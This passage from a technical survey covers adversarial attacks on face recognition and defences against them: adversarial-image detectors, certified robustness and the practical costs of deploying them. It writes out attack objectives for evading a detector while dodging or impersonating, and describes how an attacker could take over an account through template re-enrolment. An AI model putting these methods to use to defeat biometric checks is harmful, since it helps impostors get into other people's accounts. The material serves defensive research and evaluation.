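A detector trained on a fixed set of attacks often misses other kinds. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained an ordinary image classifier to detect faces attacked with FGSM, PGD and a third gradient-based method. On equal numbers of untouched and attacked faces, it was right 92% to 95% of the time for these three attacks. For an attack that warps the face and another that edits its features, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

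Massoli and colleagues' two detectors did no better on the same two attacks. Deb and colleagues trained these detectors on all six attacks in the test, but their average accuracy was still only 69% and 70%. Deb and colleagues suggest that a face network's hidden layers mostly describe identity and hold little information about tampering. However, they were comparing the detectors with their own method and may not have tuned them well. In the same study, adversarial training made ArcFace easier to dodge, the opposite of RobFR's result.

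FaceGuard avoids a fixed collection by creating new perturbations throughout training. It trains three networks together. The generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and a random vector $z$ and produces a perturbation $G(x,z)$. Its loss rewards perturbations that are small and look realistic but lower the similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x+G(x,z))$. A further term rewards variety, by comparing the perturbations that two random vectors produce for the same photograph:

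$$\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}.$$

The detector, a network with four convolutional layers, learns to separate the generator's images from untouched ones. The purifier learns to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Its loss is lower when the cleaned image matches the original person, differs little from the original photograph and gets a low score from the detector. In use, the system sends an image straight to the recognition network if the detector's score is low, and cleans it first if the score is high.

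On LFW, FaceGuard flagged 54,938 of 54,984 adversarial images (99.9%) and 28 of 9,164 untouched ones (0.3%). Nearly all the adversarial images it missed were warped faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace alone matched 34.3% of same-person pairs under attack, and cleaning the flagged images raised this to 77.5%. For pairs not under attack, the true match rate fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%, because FaceGuard cleans flagged images rather than rejecting them.

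These results are for a grey-box attacker. Deb and colleagues computed the attacks against ArcFace and did not try to evade the detector or the purifier. The generator was not trained to fool the detector either. When they tried adding that objective, the detector's accuracy fell to 50%. They took this as a reason to leave the objective out of training, but it also suggests that an attacker could fool the finished detector.

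### Adding the detector to the attack

An attacker who has the detector's weights can treat it as one more network to fool. Let $h(x')$ be the detector's score and $t$ its alarm threshold. A dodger can add a term to the Carlini–Wagner objective for face recognition and minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\Big(\max\big(\delta - D_f(x',x^r),0\big) + \max\big(h(x')-t,0\big)\Big).$$

The last term is zero when the detector does not flag the image. An impersonator keeps the last term but replaces the middle one with a term that rewards closeness to the victim.

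A linear estimate shows why evading the detector often costs little. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the gradient of the distance and the gradient of the detector's score. If the attacker cannot let the score rise at all, only the part of the first gradient at right angles to the second is useful. For positive $\rho$, this multiplies the $\ell_2$ change the attacker needs by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

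At $\rho = 0.5$, the required change is only 1.15 times as large. It doubles when $\rho$ reaches 0.87, which means that nearly every efficient way of fooling the face network would also have to raise the detector's score.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Their tests used handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 pictures, not faces. The table shows three results on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures are for an attacker who ignores the detector, and the last is for one who knows it.

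| What the detector uses | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Increase in the $\ell_2$ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, read by a separate network | 70% | 40% | Under 5% |
| Hidden layers | 81% | 28% | 34% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 95% | Not given | About fivefold |

The hidden-layer detector caught 99% of images from simpler attacks such as FGSM. It caught 81% of images from a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade it, while wrongly flagging more than a quarter of untouched pictures.

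One of the ten detectors had learned to rely on a quirk of the digit images. Their borders are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. A detector of adversarial faces trained on photographs from one source could similarly learn to rely on that source's compression or cropping.

Detecting disagreement under dropout worked best. The detector still caught 60% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's first objective, because the disagreement score varied too widely for any single value of $c$ to balance the terms. They then required many random versions of the network to give the same wrong answer, so that the detector would find no disagreement, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations were still invisible on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of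 the ten they had not completely broken. A fivefold increase would raise the median $\ell_\infty$ change needed to dodge RobFR's Softmax-IR network from 1.66 levels to about 8, though nobody has shown that the factor carries over to faces.

### Why a robust detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an altered face is closely linked to recognising the person in it. A detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and labels every input instead of raising an alarm.

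Suppose a verification system compares each image with one fixed template and outputs match, no match or alarm. It is robust on a photograph $x$ if it gives the right answer for $x$ itself and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, gives either the right answer or an alarm. Requiring the right answer for $x$ itself rules out a system that raises an alarm on every image.

The new classifier runs this system on a submitted image $\hat{x}$. If there is no alarm, it gives the system's answer. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that raises no alarm, and gives the system's answer for that image.

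Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and raises no alarm. It may find a different image, $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The original system is robust at every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so it must either answer correctly for $x'$ or raise an alarm. The search accepted $x'$ because the system raised no alarm, so the answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

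We can use the theorem to judge a detector's claimed results. Suppose a paper reported that a detector of adversarial faces had 99% robust accuracy at 8 levels, counting alarms on attacked images as successes. If this were true, the theorem would imply that a slow recogniser exists with 99% robust accuracy at 4 levels. That would be a breakthrough in face recognition itself, because RobFR's PGD-trained network is only 91.3% accurate even without an attack.

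Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors of adversarial images. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the detectors' designers had tested only attacks that weren't built to evade the detector. Robust classifiers have improved since then, but some of the claims still look implausible. One detector's results imply a classifier with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, while the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 75.3% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

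The argument does not prove that the 12 claims are false. The classifier it constructs is impractically slow, because searching all the images around $\hat{x}$ is intractable for a deep network, and slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because lack of training data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than lack of computing power, but does not claim to have settled the question.

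The theorem also allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Tramèr proves the reverse as well, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. This detector raises an alarm whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the submitted one would get a different answer, so it also raises false alarms on every untouched photograph where the classifier is not robust. Such a detector, built from RobFR's PGD-trained network with $\epsilon/2$ set to 10 levels, would flag nearly half of genuine pairs.

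The theorem does not cover glasses and stickers. Its proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but patches are usually measured by the size of one connected area, which does not obey it. Two small patches in different places can add up to a change that no single small patch could make.

### Detecting patterned hats and glasses

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) tests a detector against such patterns. The attacker digitally adds either glasses or a pattern across the forehead, as on a hat. The detector chooses two random points in the image and draws a horizontal and a vertical line through each, which cuts the face into nine pieces of different sizes. It enlarges each piece, runs it through the same network, and rejects the image if the network flags any piece. The attacker must therefore keep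 the network from flagging any of the nine pieces without knowing where the cuts will fall.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained one detector that processes the whole image and another that always cuts it into nine equal pieces. All three detectors caught nearly every attack that was not designed to evade them. The researchers then added the detector to the attacker's objective. In the first test, the attacker knew the detector's design but computed the attack on a detector with a different network architecture. In the second, the attacker had the detector's own weights. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

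| Detector | Hats, design known | Glasses, design known | Hats, weights known | Glasses, weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 8.7–46.6% | 3.3–18.5% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Nine equal pieces | 0% | 0–0.1% | 95.3% | 68.6% |
| Nine random pieces | 0–3.8% | 0–0.6% | 59.1% | 36.5% |

The detectors in this table accepted between 98.7% and 100% of unaltered faces, so their false alarm rates were at most 1.3%. Random cutting clearly helped, and it caught many attacks even when the attacker had the weights. However, evading it barely reduced the attacker's similarity to the victim. For impersonation with a hat, the average cosine was 0.457 when the attacker didn't account for the detector and 0.447 when the attacker accounted for the random-piece detector.

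The figures of 59.1% and 36.5% probably understate what a white-box attacker can do, because the attack objective gave the detector a weight of only 0.001. In a separate test where the attacker knew only the design, raising this weight to 0.1 increased the share of glasses attacks that passed a random-piece detector from 0.6% to 9.1%. Xie and colleagues did not repeat this test with an attacker who also knew the trained weights. The attacks were also digital, so the results do not show how a camera would affect the pattern or the detector.

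False alarms became more common when the test faces came from a different source than the training faces. A random-piece detector trained on one collection of celebrity photographs and tested on another rejected 3.8% of unaltered faces.

### Recent detectors

Newer detectors generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. FeatureLens, which uses general photographs rather than faces, was between 97.8% and 99.9% accurate when trained and tested on the same attack. For attacks missing from its training data, accuracy fell as low as 86.2%. These figures come from equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so at 99.7% accuracy the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6%.

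Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight-line rule can separate an image from its attacked version if the attack shifts the 51 numbers far enough. The proof uses a separate line for each pair of images, so it does not show that one rule works for all of them. An attacker could still look for a perturbation that hardly shifts the numbers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a detector on CLIP, a public network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They added about 0.6 million trainable parameters and trained them on roughly 2,000 untouched and 8,000 attacked faces. The detector was about 99.9% accurate when trained on examples of all eight attacks. When it was trained on FGSM alone, its accuracy on the attack least similar to FGSM was 94.5%.

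Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate false alarm rate. Their two measures, accuracy and F1 score, together suggest that only about 7% of the test images were untouched. If so, a detector that flagged every image would be 93% accurate, and the false alarm rate could be almost 2% even with an accuracy of 99.87%. The smallest perturbation budget they tested was 5 levels, about three times the median change needed to dodge RobFR's undefended networks, and smaller perturbations are usually harder to detect.

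Neither group tested an attack that tries to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner recommended such a test in 2017, along with reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 2025 results are therefore evidence that the detectors work against attackers who are careless or do not know about them, but not that they work against white-box attackers.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

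Even a false alarm rate of 1% is high for a busy system. Suppose a bank handles a million genuine attempts a day and ten attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 99%. It catches about ten attacks and raises 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. Better detection hardly helps, because catching the last 1% of attacks would add one real alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

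At FaceGuard's measured false alarm rate of 0.31%, the bank would still have about 3,100 false alarms a day. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce them but let more attacks through. Small tests cannot show that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as the bank needs. Xie and colleagues' random-piece detector raised no false alarms on 526 untouched faces in the test where the attacker knew the model's weights, but with so few faces, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 false alarms a day.

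The harm an alarm does to customers depends on what the system does next. Automatically cleaning the photograph or asking for a second one is tolerable for 10,000 customers, but locking their accounts is not. Asking for a second photograph also gives an attacker another try.

### Liveness checks look for something else

Many face recognition systems already include a liveness check, also called presentation attack detection, to distinguish a living face from a mask, a printed photograph or a video replayed on a screen. It may look for the texture of paper or for missing depth and movement. Kilany and Mahfouz separate these spoofing attacks from adversarial perturbations, though they count eyeglasses among the spoofs.

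A system exposed to both adversarial attacks and video replays needs a liveness check as well as an adversarial-image detector. A liveness check may pass someone wearing adversarial glasses, because a living person is in front of the camera. Faint noise added to a genuine selfie also leaves the signs of a living face in place. An adversarial-image detector misses an unaltered video of the victim played on a screen, because the video contains no perturbation to find.

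A liveness check can still make adversarial attacks harder by forcing the attacker to appear in person and wear an adversarial pattern, but only if they cannot replace the camera's picture with their own file. Liveness networks on phones are also as exposed as face networks, and an attacker who has extracted one can add its score to the attack's objective, as they would a detector's.

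## Can robustness be proved for face recognition?

Testing a detector, or any other defence described so far, shows only that the attacks tried against it failed. For some networks, a program can compute a distance around a photograph and prove that no change to the pixels within that distance alters the decision, whatever method the attacker uses. Such proofs now exist for face recognition, but they cover only changes of limited total size, and the method that works with ordinary networks needs thousands of passes through the network for each photograph.

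### What a certificate guarantees

This distance is the certified radius. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, stress that even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot find an adversarial image inside it, because none exists. If $R$ is the certified radius of an image pair, $m$ its true minimum perturbation and $m_{\text{attack}}$ the smallest perturbation that any attack has found, then

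$$R \le m \le m_{\text{attack}}.$$

A better attack can lower the figure on the right but never push it below $R$. For RobFR's PGD-trained network, the median on the right is 10.34 levels for dodging, but there is no proven figure on the left. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, that how robust a network is and how easy it is to analyse are independent. A network may be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, and one that is easy to analyse may have tiny radii.

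A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the system mistakes a stranger for the account holder, the certificate shows that it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system gets right with a certified radius of at least some chosen size.

A bank could also check the radius when a query arrives, and accept only matches with a certified radius of at least 1. An impostor whose unaltered photograph does not match could not then get in by changing it by a length of 1 or less, because if the altered image matched with that radius, the certificate would guarantee that the original matched too. However, the bank would also turn away genuine users whose photographs match with a smaller radius.

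Brau and colleagues explain that the exact value of $m$ is impractical to compute for large networks because deciding whether an ordinary network is robust at a given distance is NP-complete. The running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Zhang and Sun (2025), who introduced ROBFACE in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, also call formal analysis of face networks extremely time-consuming. Practical methods instead compute a radius that is smaller than $m$ but quick to find.

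### Why comparing angles needs a different proof

Most proofs rely on the Lipschitz constant of a network, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a network $F$ has constant $L$, then for any two images

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

For a classifier, $F(x)$ is a list of class scores. If the top score leads the runner-up by $M$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

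can reverse their order. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35.

An open-set face network compares faces by the angle between their embeddings, not by class scores. It computes a feature vector $F(x)$ of any length, then divides it by its length to get the embedding. If $F(x)$ is short, this division can greatly magnify a small change. Moving the feature vector by 0.5 can turn it by up to 30° if its length is 1, but by less than 3° if its length is 10. A bound on how far $F(x)$ moves therefore bounds the angle only when the length of $F(x)$ is also taken into account.

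### The certified radius of a Lipschitz face network

Paik and colleagues say their robustness certificate is the first for open-set face recognition. Their main theorem is that a face network is certifiably robust if it is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_2$ norm, meaning that a change to the image never produces a larger change in the feature vector.

Elementary geometry shows where the radius comes from. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the feature vector and the stored template, and $\tau$ the largest angle that counts as a match. The feature vectors that match form a cone around the template. To change the decision, an attacker has to move $F(x)$ to the surface of this cone. If $\theta$ and $\tau$ differ by less than 90°, the shortest way there has length

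$$R = \|F(x)\|_2\,\sin|\tau-\theta|.$$

The feature vector can't change by more than the image does, so $R$ is a certified radius. The formula covers both dodging, where the feature vector starts inside the cone, and impersonation, where it starts outside.

In the earlier example with the public ArcFace threshold, the woman's two photographs were 49.5° apart and the threshold was 73.5°, which leaves a margin of 24°. The sine of 24° is 0.41. If a 1-Lipschitz network produced these angles with a feature vector of length 1, the radius would be 0.41 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 37,632 values, that is about half a level per value. With a vector of length 10, the radius would be 4.1, or 5.3 levels per value.

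Paik and colleagues also found that the radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector, which makes training difficult. When they applied a training method to typical face recognition systems, the radii were very small. This is probably because losses such as ArcFace depend only on angles, so longer vectors do not reduce the loss. Multiplying every vector by ten does not help, because it also raises the Lipschitz constant to 10. The researchers propose another training method that gives much larger radii. They describe their implementation as a proof of concept, and it is the certified network that the synthetic faces described earlier could fool.

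The photographs themselves also limit the radius. Suppose photograph $x$ matches a template and photograph $y$, of somebody else, does not. The certified regions around them cannot overlap, since an image in both would have to match and not match, so

$$R(x) + R(y) \le \|x-y\|_2.$$

If the two crops differ by 30 levels (root mean square), their distance is about 23 and the two radii can average at most 11.4, which leaves room for useful certificates. But two photographs of one person in different light may differ by more than 30 levels. The network must not respond to that change, yet it must respond to the smaller change between two people almost as strongly as its Lipschitz limit allows.

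For the bank, requiring a minimum radius is the same as setting a stricter threshold. With feature vectors of length 10, a required radius of 1 lowers the largest acceptable angle from 73.5° to 67.8°, which raises the minimum cosine from 0.28 to 0.38. A required radius of 6.1, enough to cover a change of 8 levels in every pixel value, lowers the angle to about 36° and raises the minimum cosine to 0.81. The woman's photographs, which have a cosine of 0.65, would then be rejected.

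### Building the network, and the state of the method in 2026

Every ordinary convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly takes too much computation to be practical. A quicker estimate multiplies the constants of the layers. If each of 50 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 640 million, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1.

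The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. A designer can keep the constant at 1 by dividing the matrix by this value or by restricting training to orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. The common activation function ReLU already has a constant of 1. Training takes more computation because the program has to maintain the constraint. For many designs, developers can store the constrained weights after training, and recognition then runs as fast as in an ordinary network. One pass through the network gives both the decision and the radius.

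Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's top score was 10.2 above the next highest, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 1.1 levels.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Training for larger radii reduces clean accuracy further, and developers can adjust the balance through settings in the loss. More training data helps slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters and report the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, three general image collections.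 Transformers, now common in image recognition, remain a problem because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*LipSim* (2023) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to copy the embeddings of DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Developers might be able to copy the embeddings of a strong face network in the same way, though the copy would have to keep the fine distinctions between people who look alike.

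The program that computes the radius can also be wrong. The power method, a popular way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below. If it stops early and returns 1 when the true value is 1.25, the program overstates the radius by a quarter. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that exposed exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz classifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial images existed within that distance.

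### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network, so the developer does not need to control the Lipschitz constant. The system adds independent random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and takes the most common answer. Unlike the noise defences described earlier, this vote comes with a proof of robustness.

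The proof relies on the overlap between clouds of noisy images. The noisy copies of a photograph form a cloud around it, and the copies of a slightly altered photograph form a cloud that overlaps the first almost completely. The network must answer the same way wherever they overlap, so a small change to the photograph can shift only a few votes. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, give the exact limit, which comes from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues. If an answer has a share $p$ of the votes, a change of length $\epsilon$ leaves it with at least

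$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. When the two leading answers have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

When $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius $R$ is 0.32. Changing every value in a 112 by 112 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length $194 \times 8/255 = 6.1$, about 19 times $R$. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.4/255.

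Using more noisy copies cannot close this gap. Even if all 10,000 copies give the same answer, a statistical test at a significance of 0.001 shows only that the true share giving that answer is at least 99.93%. The radius is then $3.2\sigma$, or 0.80. Using 100,000 copies raises it only to $3.8\sigma$. To reach a radius of 6.1 with 10,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be 1.9, almost twice the range from black to white.

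Even $\sigma = 0.25$ means noise of 64 levels, which hides much of the detail in a face. Sharad and colleagues found that noise less than a quarter as strong lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by nearly six percentage points. Training on noisy photographs recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a face recognition system would need to recover almost all of it to stay usable at a low false match rate.

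The delay is the same as for region-based classification, which also uses 10,000 copies. The guarantee is only statistical, so at a significance of 0.001, a bank with a million queries a day could issue up to 1,000 wrong certificates a day. Tightening the significance to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from $3.2\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$.

### Smoothing a match or an embedding

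Verification against one stored template has two outcomes, match and non-match, so the system can compare each noisy copy with the template and take a majority vote. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short codes that help platforms recognise copies of known pictures. As in face verification, the attacker may alter only the query, not the reference. With two outcomes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The study also adds an imperceptible perturbation to the reference picture before registering it, which makes matches more secure and enlarges the radius. An operator who controls enrolment could try the same with face templates.

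Voting is less suitable for identification, where noisy copies may scatter their votes among many people in the gallery. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), on searching for similar images, averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that if every embedding has length one, the average embedding $g(x)$ has the Lipschitz constant

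$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a system accepts a match when $g(x)$ is within a distance $d$ of the template $t$. An accepted photograph then has the certified radius

$$R = \frac{d-\|g(x)-t\|_2}{L}.$$

In the earlier example, the distance threshold is $\sqrt{1.432} = 1.20$ and the woman's distance is $\sqrt{0.70} = 0.84$. If smoothing left these distances unchanged, $\sigma = 0.25$ would give a radius of only 0.11. Even a photograph whose average embedding equalled the template exactly would have a radius of 0.37, because an embedding of length one can move only a short distance.

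The table compares these guarantees with the changes that attacks needed in RobFR. The last column spreads each length evenly over the 37,632 values.

| Change to the image | Length | Levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed harmless: average embedding, example pair | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Guaranteed harmless: vote of 90% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Guaranteed harmless: all 10,000 votes agree | 0.80 | 1.1 |
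| Median Carlini–Wagner dodging attack, undefended Softmax-IR | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Median Carlini–Wagner dodging attack, PGD-trained network | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Every value changed by 8 levels | 6.1 | 8.0 |

At this noise level, two of the three guarantees are smaller than the change needed to fool an undefended network on a typical pair. They still rule out any successful attack within their limits, including by methods not yet invented, but they would not stop existing attacks that make larger changes.

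For identification, the relevant boundary lies halfway between the two closest templates, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The distance from the average embedding to this boundary is

$$\gamma = \frac{\|t_2-g(x)\|_2^2-\|t_1-g(x)\|_2^2}{2\,\|t_2-t_1\|_2},$$

and the certified radius is $\gamma/L$. Pautov and colleagues print the formula with the denominator's length squared, which overstates the radius when the templates are less than 1 apart, as those of two similar-looking people might be. They tested the method on birds and other general images, with a small network. On a Tesla V100 graphics card, certifying one bird picture took an average of 0.04 seconds with the sample setting at 1,000, 0.5 seconds at 10,000 and 4.7 seconds at 100,000. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, apply a smoothing certificate to voice recognition,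 which also compares embeddings with those of enrolled people.

Kumar and Goldstein replace the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs can shift an average but not this centre. The practical version guarantees, with 99% probability, that the centre moves by no more than three times the radius of a ball that holds a required share of the outputs. Certifying the woman's match at a length of 0.32 with $\sigma = 0.25$ would require slightly more than 90% of the noisy embeddings to lie within 0.12 of the centre, or about 7°, which is demanding under noise of 64 levels.

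### Certifying changes of pose, age and glasses

Smoothing can also certify robustness to edits of a face if the system adds the noise to an image generator's latent code instead of to the pixels. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* does this with StyleGAN and five directions in the latent code: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The researchers judged by eye how far they could move along each direction before the face stopped looking like the same person. They allowed a distance of 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for each of the others.

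They first attacked 5,000 of 100,000 synthetic people with PGD inside this region. ArcFace still recognised 84.9%, and two versions of FaceNet recognised 76.9% and 71.0%. They then ran certification on 500 people, using 100 noisy faces to pick the most likely identity and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They describe certified accuracy within the same region as "remarkably low".

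The certificates do not show that stronger attacks can fool these networks, although the researchers conclude this and may well be right. A small certified radius means that the proof failed beyond that distance, not that an adversarial face exists there. The certificates also apply to smoothed versions of the networks, which average over noisy faces, whereas PGD attacked the original networks. A second attack, which looked for the smallest successful change, gave no sign of a hidden weakness either. It fooled the networks on all 5,000 faces, but only 3 to 13 of those changes, depending on the network, fell inside the permitted region.

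The noise itself probably explains much of the gap. To certify the full smile change of 0.8 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the network must give the same identity to about 95% of the noisy faces. But at that noise level, 69% of them exceed the limit of 0.2 for gender, so by the study's own standard they may no longer show the same person, and a sensible network would fail the test. The results therefore show only that smoothing could prove little about networks that were not trained on such noise. The true robustness of these networks is unknown, except that it cannot exceed their accuracy under attack.

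### Proofs against glasses and stickers

Like adversarial training on faint noise, an $\ell_2$ certificate is of little use against a printed pattern. Certified patch defences assume that the attacker can alter only a limited area, but by any amount. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced one that classifies many narrow strips of a picture separately and counts each result as a vote. A patch can alter only the votes of the strips it touches, so if the winning answer leads by more than twice the number of those strips, no pattern inside the patch can change the result. They tested the method on digits and pictures of objects.

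The same rule would be much harder to satisfy for faces. Suppose a system divides a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 112 overlapping horizontal strips, each 12 rows high, with strips that reach the bottom edge continuing from the top. Glasses 25 rows high touch 36 of them. To certify a match, the lead must exceed 72 votes, so at least 93 of the 112 strips must each match the template on their own. Each strip shows about a ninth of the face, and many contain only forehead or chin, which may be too little to tell one person from another at a low false match rate. Strips 30 rows high would show more of the face, but the glasses would then touch 54 of them, and 111 of the 112 would have to match. Either version takes 112 passes through the network for each photograph.

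## What does it take to run these defences in a working system?

Adversarial training and provable robustness both require a new face network. An operator who installs one must also replace every enrolled user's stored template, choose a new match threshold, and deal with genuine users the new network rejects. Filters and detectors avoid most of this work but add delay or false alarms. Operators can also protect a system without changing the network, for example by asking for a PIN as well as a face. This may help more against impersonation than any defence described so far.

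### Replacing the stored templates

Embeddings from separately trained networks are not comparable, so a new face network cannot use the old one's templates. The usual solution is to recompute every template from the enrolment photographs, which *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes as potentially prohibitive for large galleries.

A processor that handles 100 photographs a second can process a million in 2.8 hours, which is a minor job for a bank. Shen and colleagues mention galleries of billions of images, and the same processor would take 116 days to process one billion.

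An operator that no longer has the photographs, whether for privacy reasons or lack of storage, cannot recompute the templates, as *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2022) points out. Everyone then has to enrol again, which would take a million people about 33,000 hours in total at two minutes each. A border gate that compares travellers with the photograph in their passport chip avoids the problem because it computes a fresh template each time.

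An operator might instead replace each template when its owner next logs in. This is risky because the old network has to approve that login. An attacker who fools the old network could have their own face stored as the victim's new template, and the new network would then accept them without any adversarial image. Asking for a second proof of identity before replacing a template reduces this risk.

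### Training a new network to work with old templates

Shen and colleagues propose backward-compatible training, which lets a new network work with old templates. They keep the old network's class vectors $W_{\text{old}}$ fixed and train the new network $f_\omega$ to work with them as well as with its own class vectors $W_{\text{new}}$:

$$\min_{\omega,\,W_{\text{new}}}\ L(f_\omega, W_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L(f_\omega, W_{\text{old}}).$$

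The second term pulls each new embedding towards the place where the old network would have put that person. The researchers count a new network as compatible if it matches faces against the old templates more accurately than the old network did. They report that networks trained this way met that criterion in their face recognition tests.

Training a new network to work with the old one's stored templates loses much of the benefit of upgrading. *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* compares true match rates at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The old network reached 93.36%, and a new one trained independently, with recomputed templates, reached 96.35%. A compatible network reached 93.88% against the old templates, about a sixth of the possible gain. Recomputing the templates with the compatible network raised this only to 94.62%. A simpler method, which penalised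 any difference between old and new embeddings, matched 0.12% of same-person pairs across the two versions.

*Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by shifting the targets the new network must align with. All these methods are meant to preserve accuracy and may not preserve robustness. Adversarial training tends to crowd embeddings together, while the compatibility term keeps them where the old network placed them, so the two could conflict.

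### Setting the threshold again

A new network also needs a new match threshold. Ordinary face networks typically keep false matches to 0.1% with a cosine similarity threshold of about 0.24, but RobFR's PGD-trained ArcFace network needed 0.590. Keeping the old threshold would let in far more impostors.

At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a million comparisons produce about ten false matches. This gives only a rough estimate of the rate, because chance alone could make the count anything from 4 to 16. Ten million comparisons give a more precise estimate, with about 100 false matches and a range of 80 to 120. One photograph each of 4,500 people provides about ten million pairs, but many of these pairs share a person, so the true uncertainty is larger.

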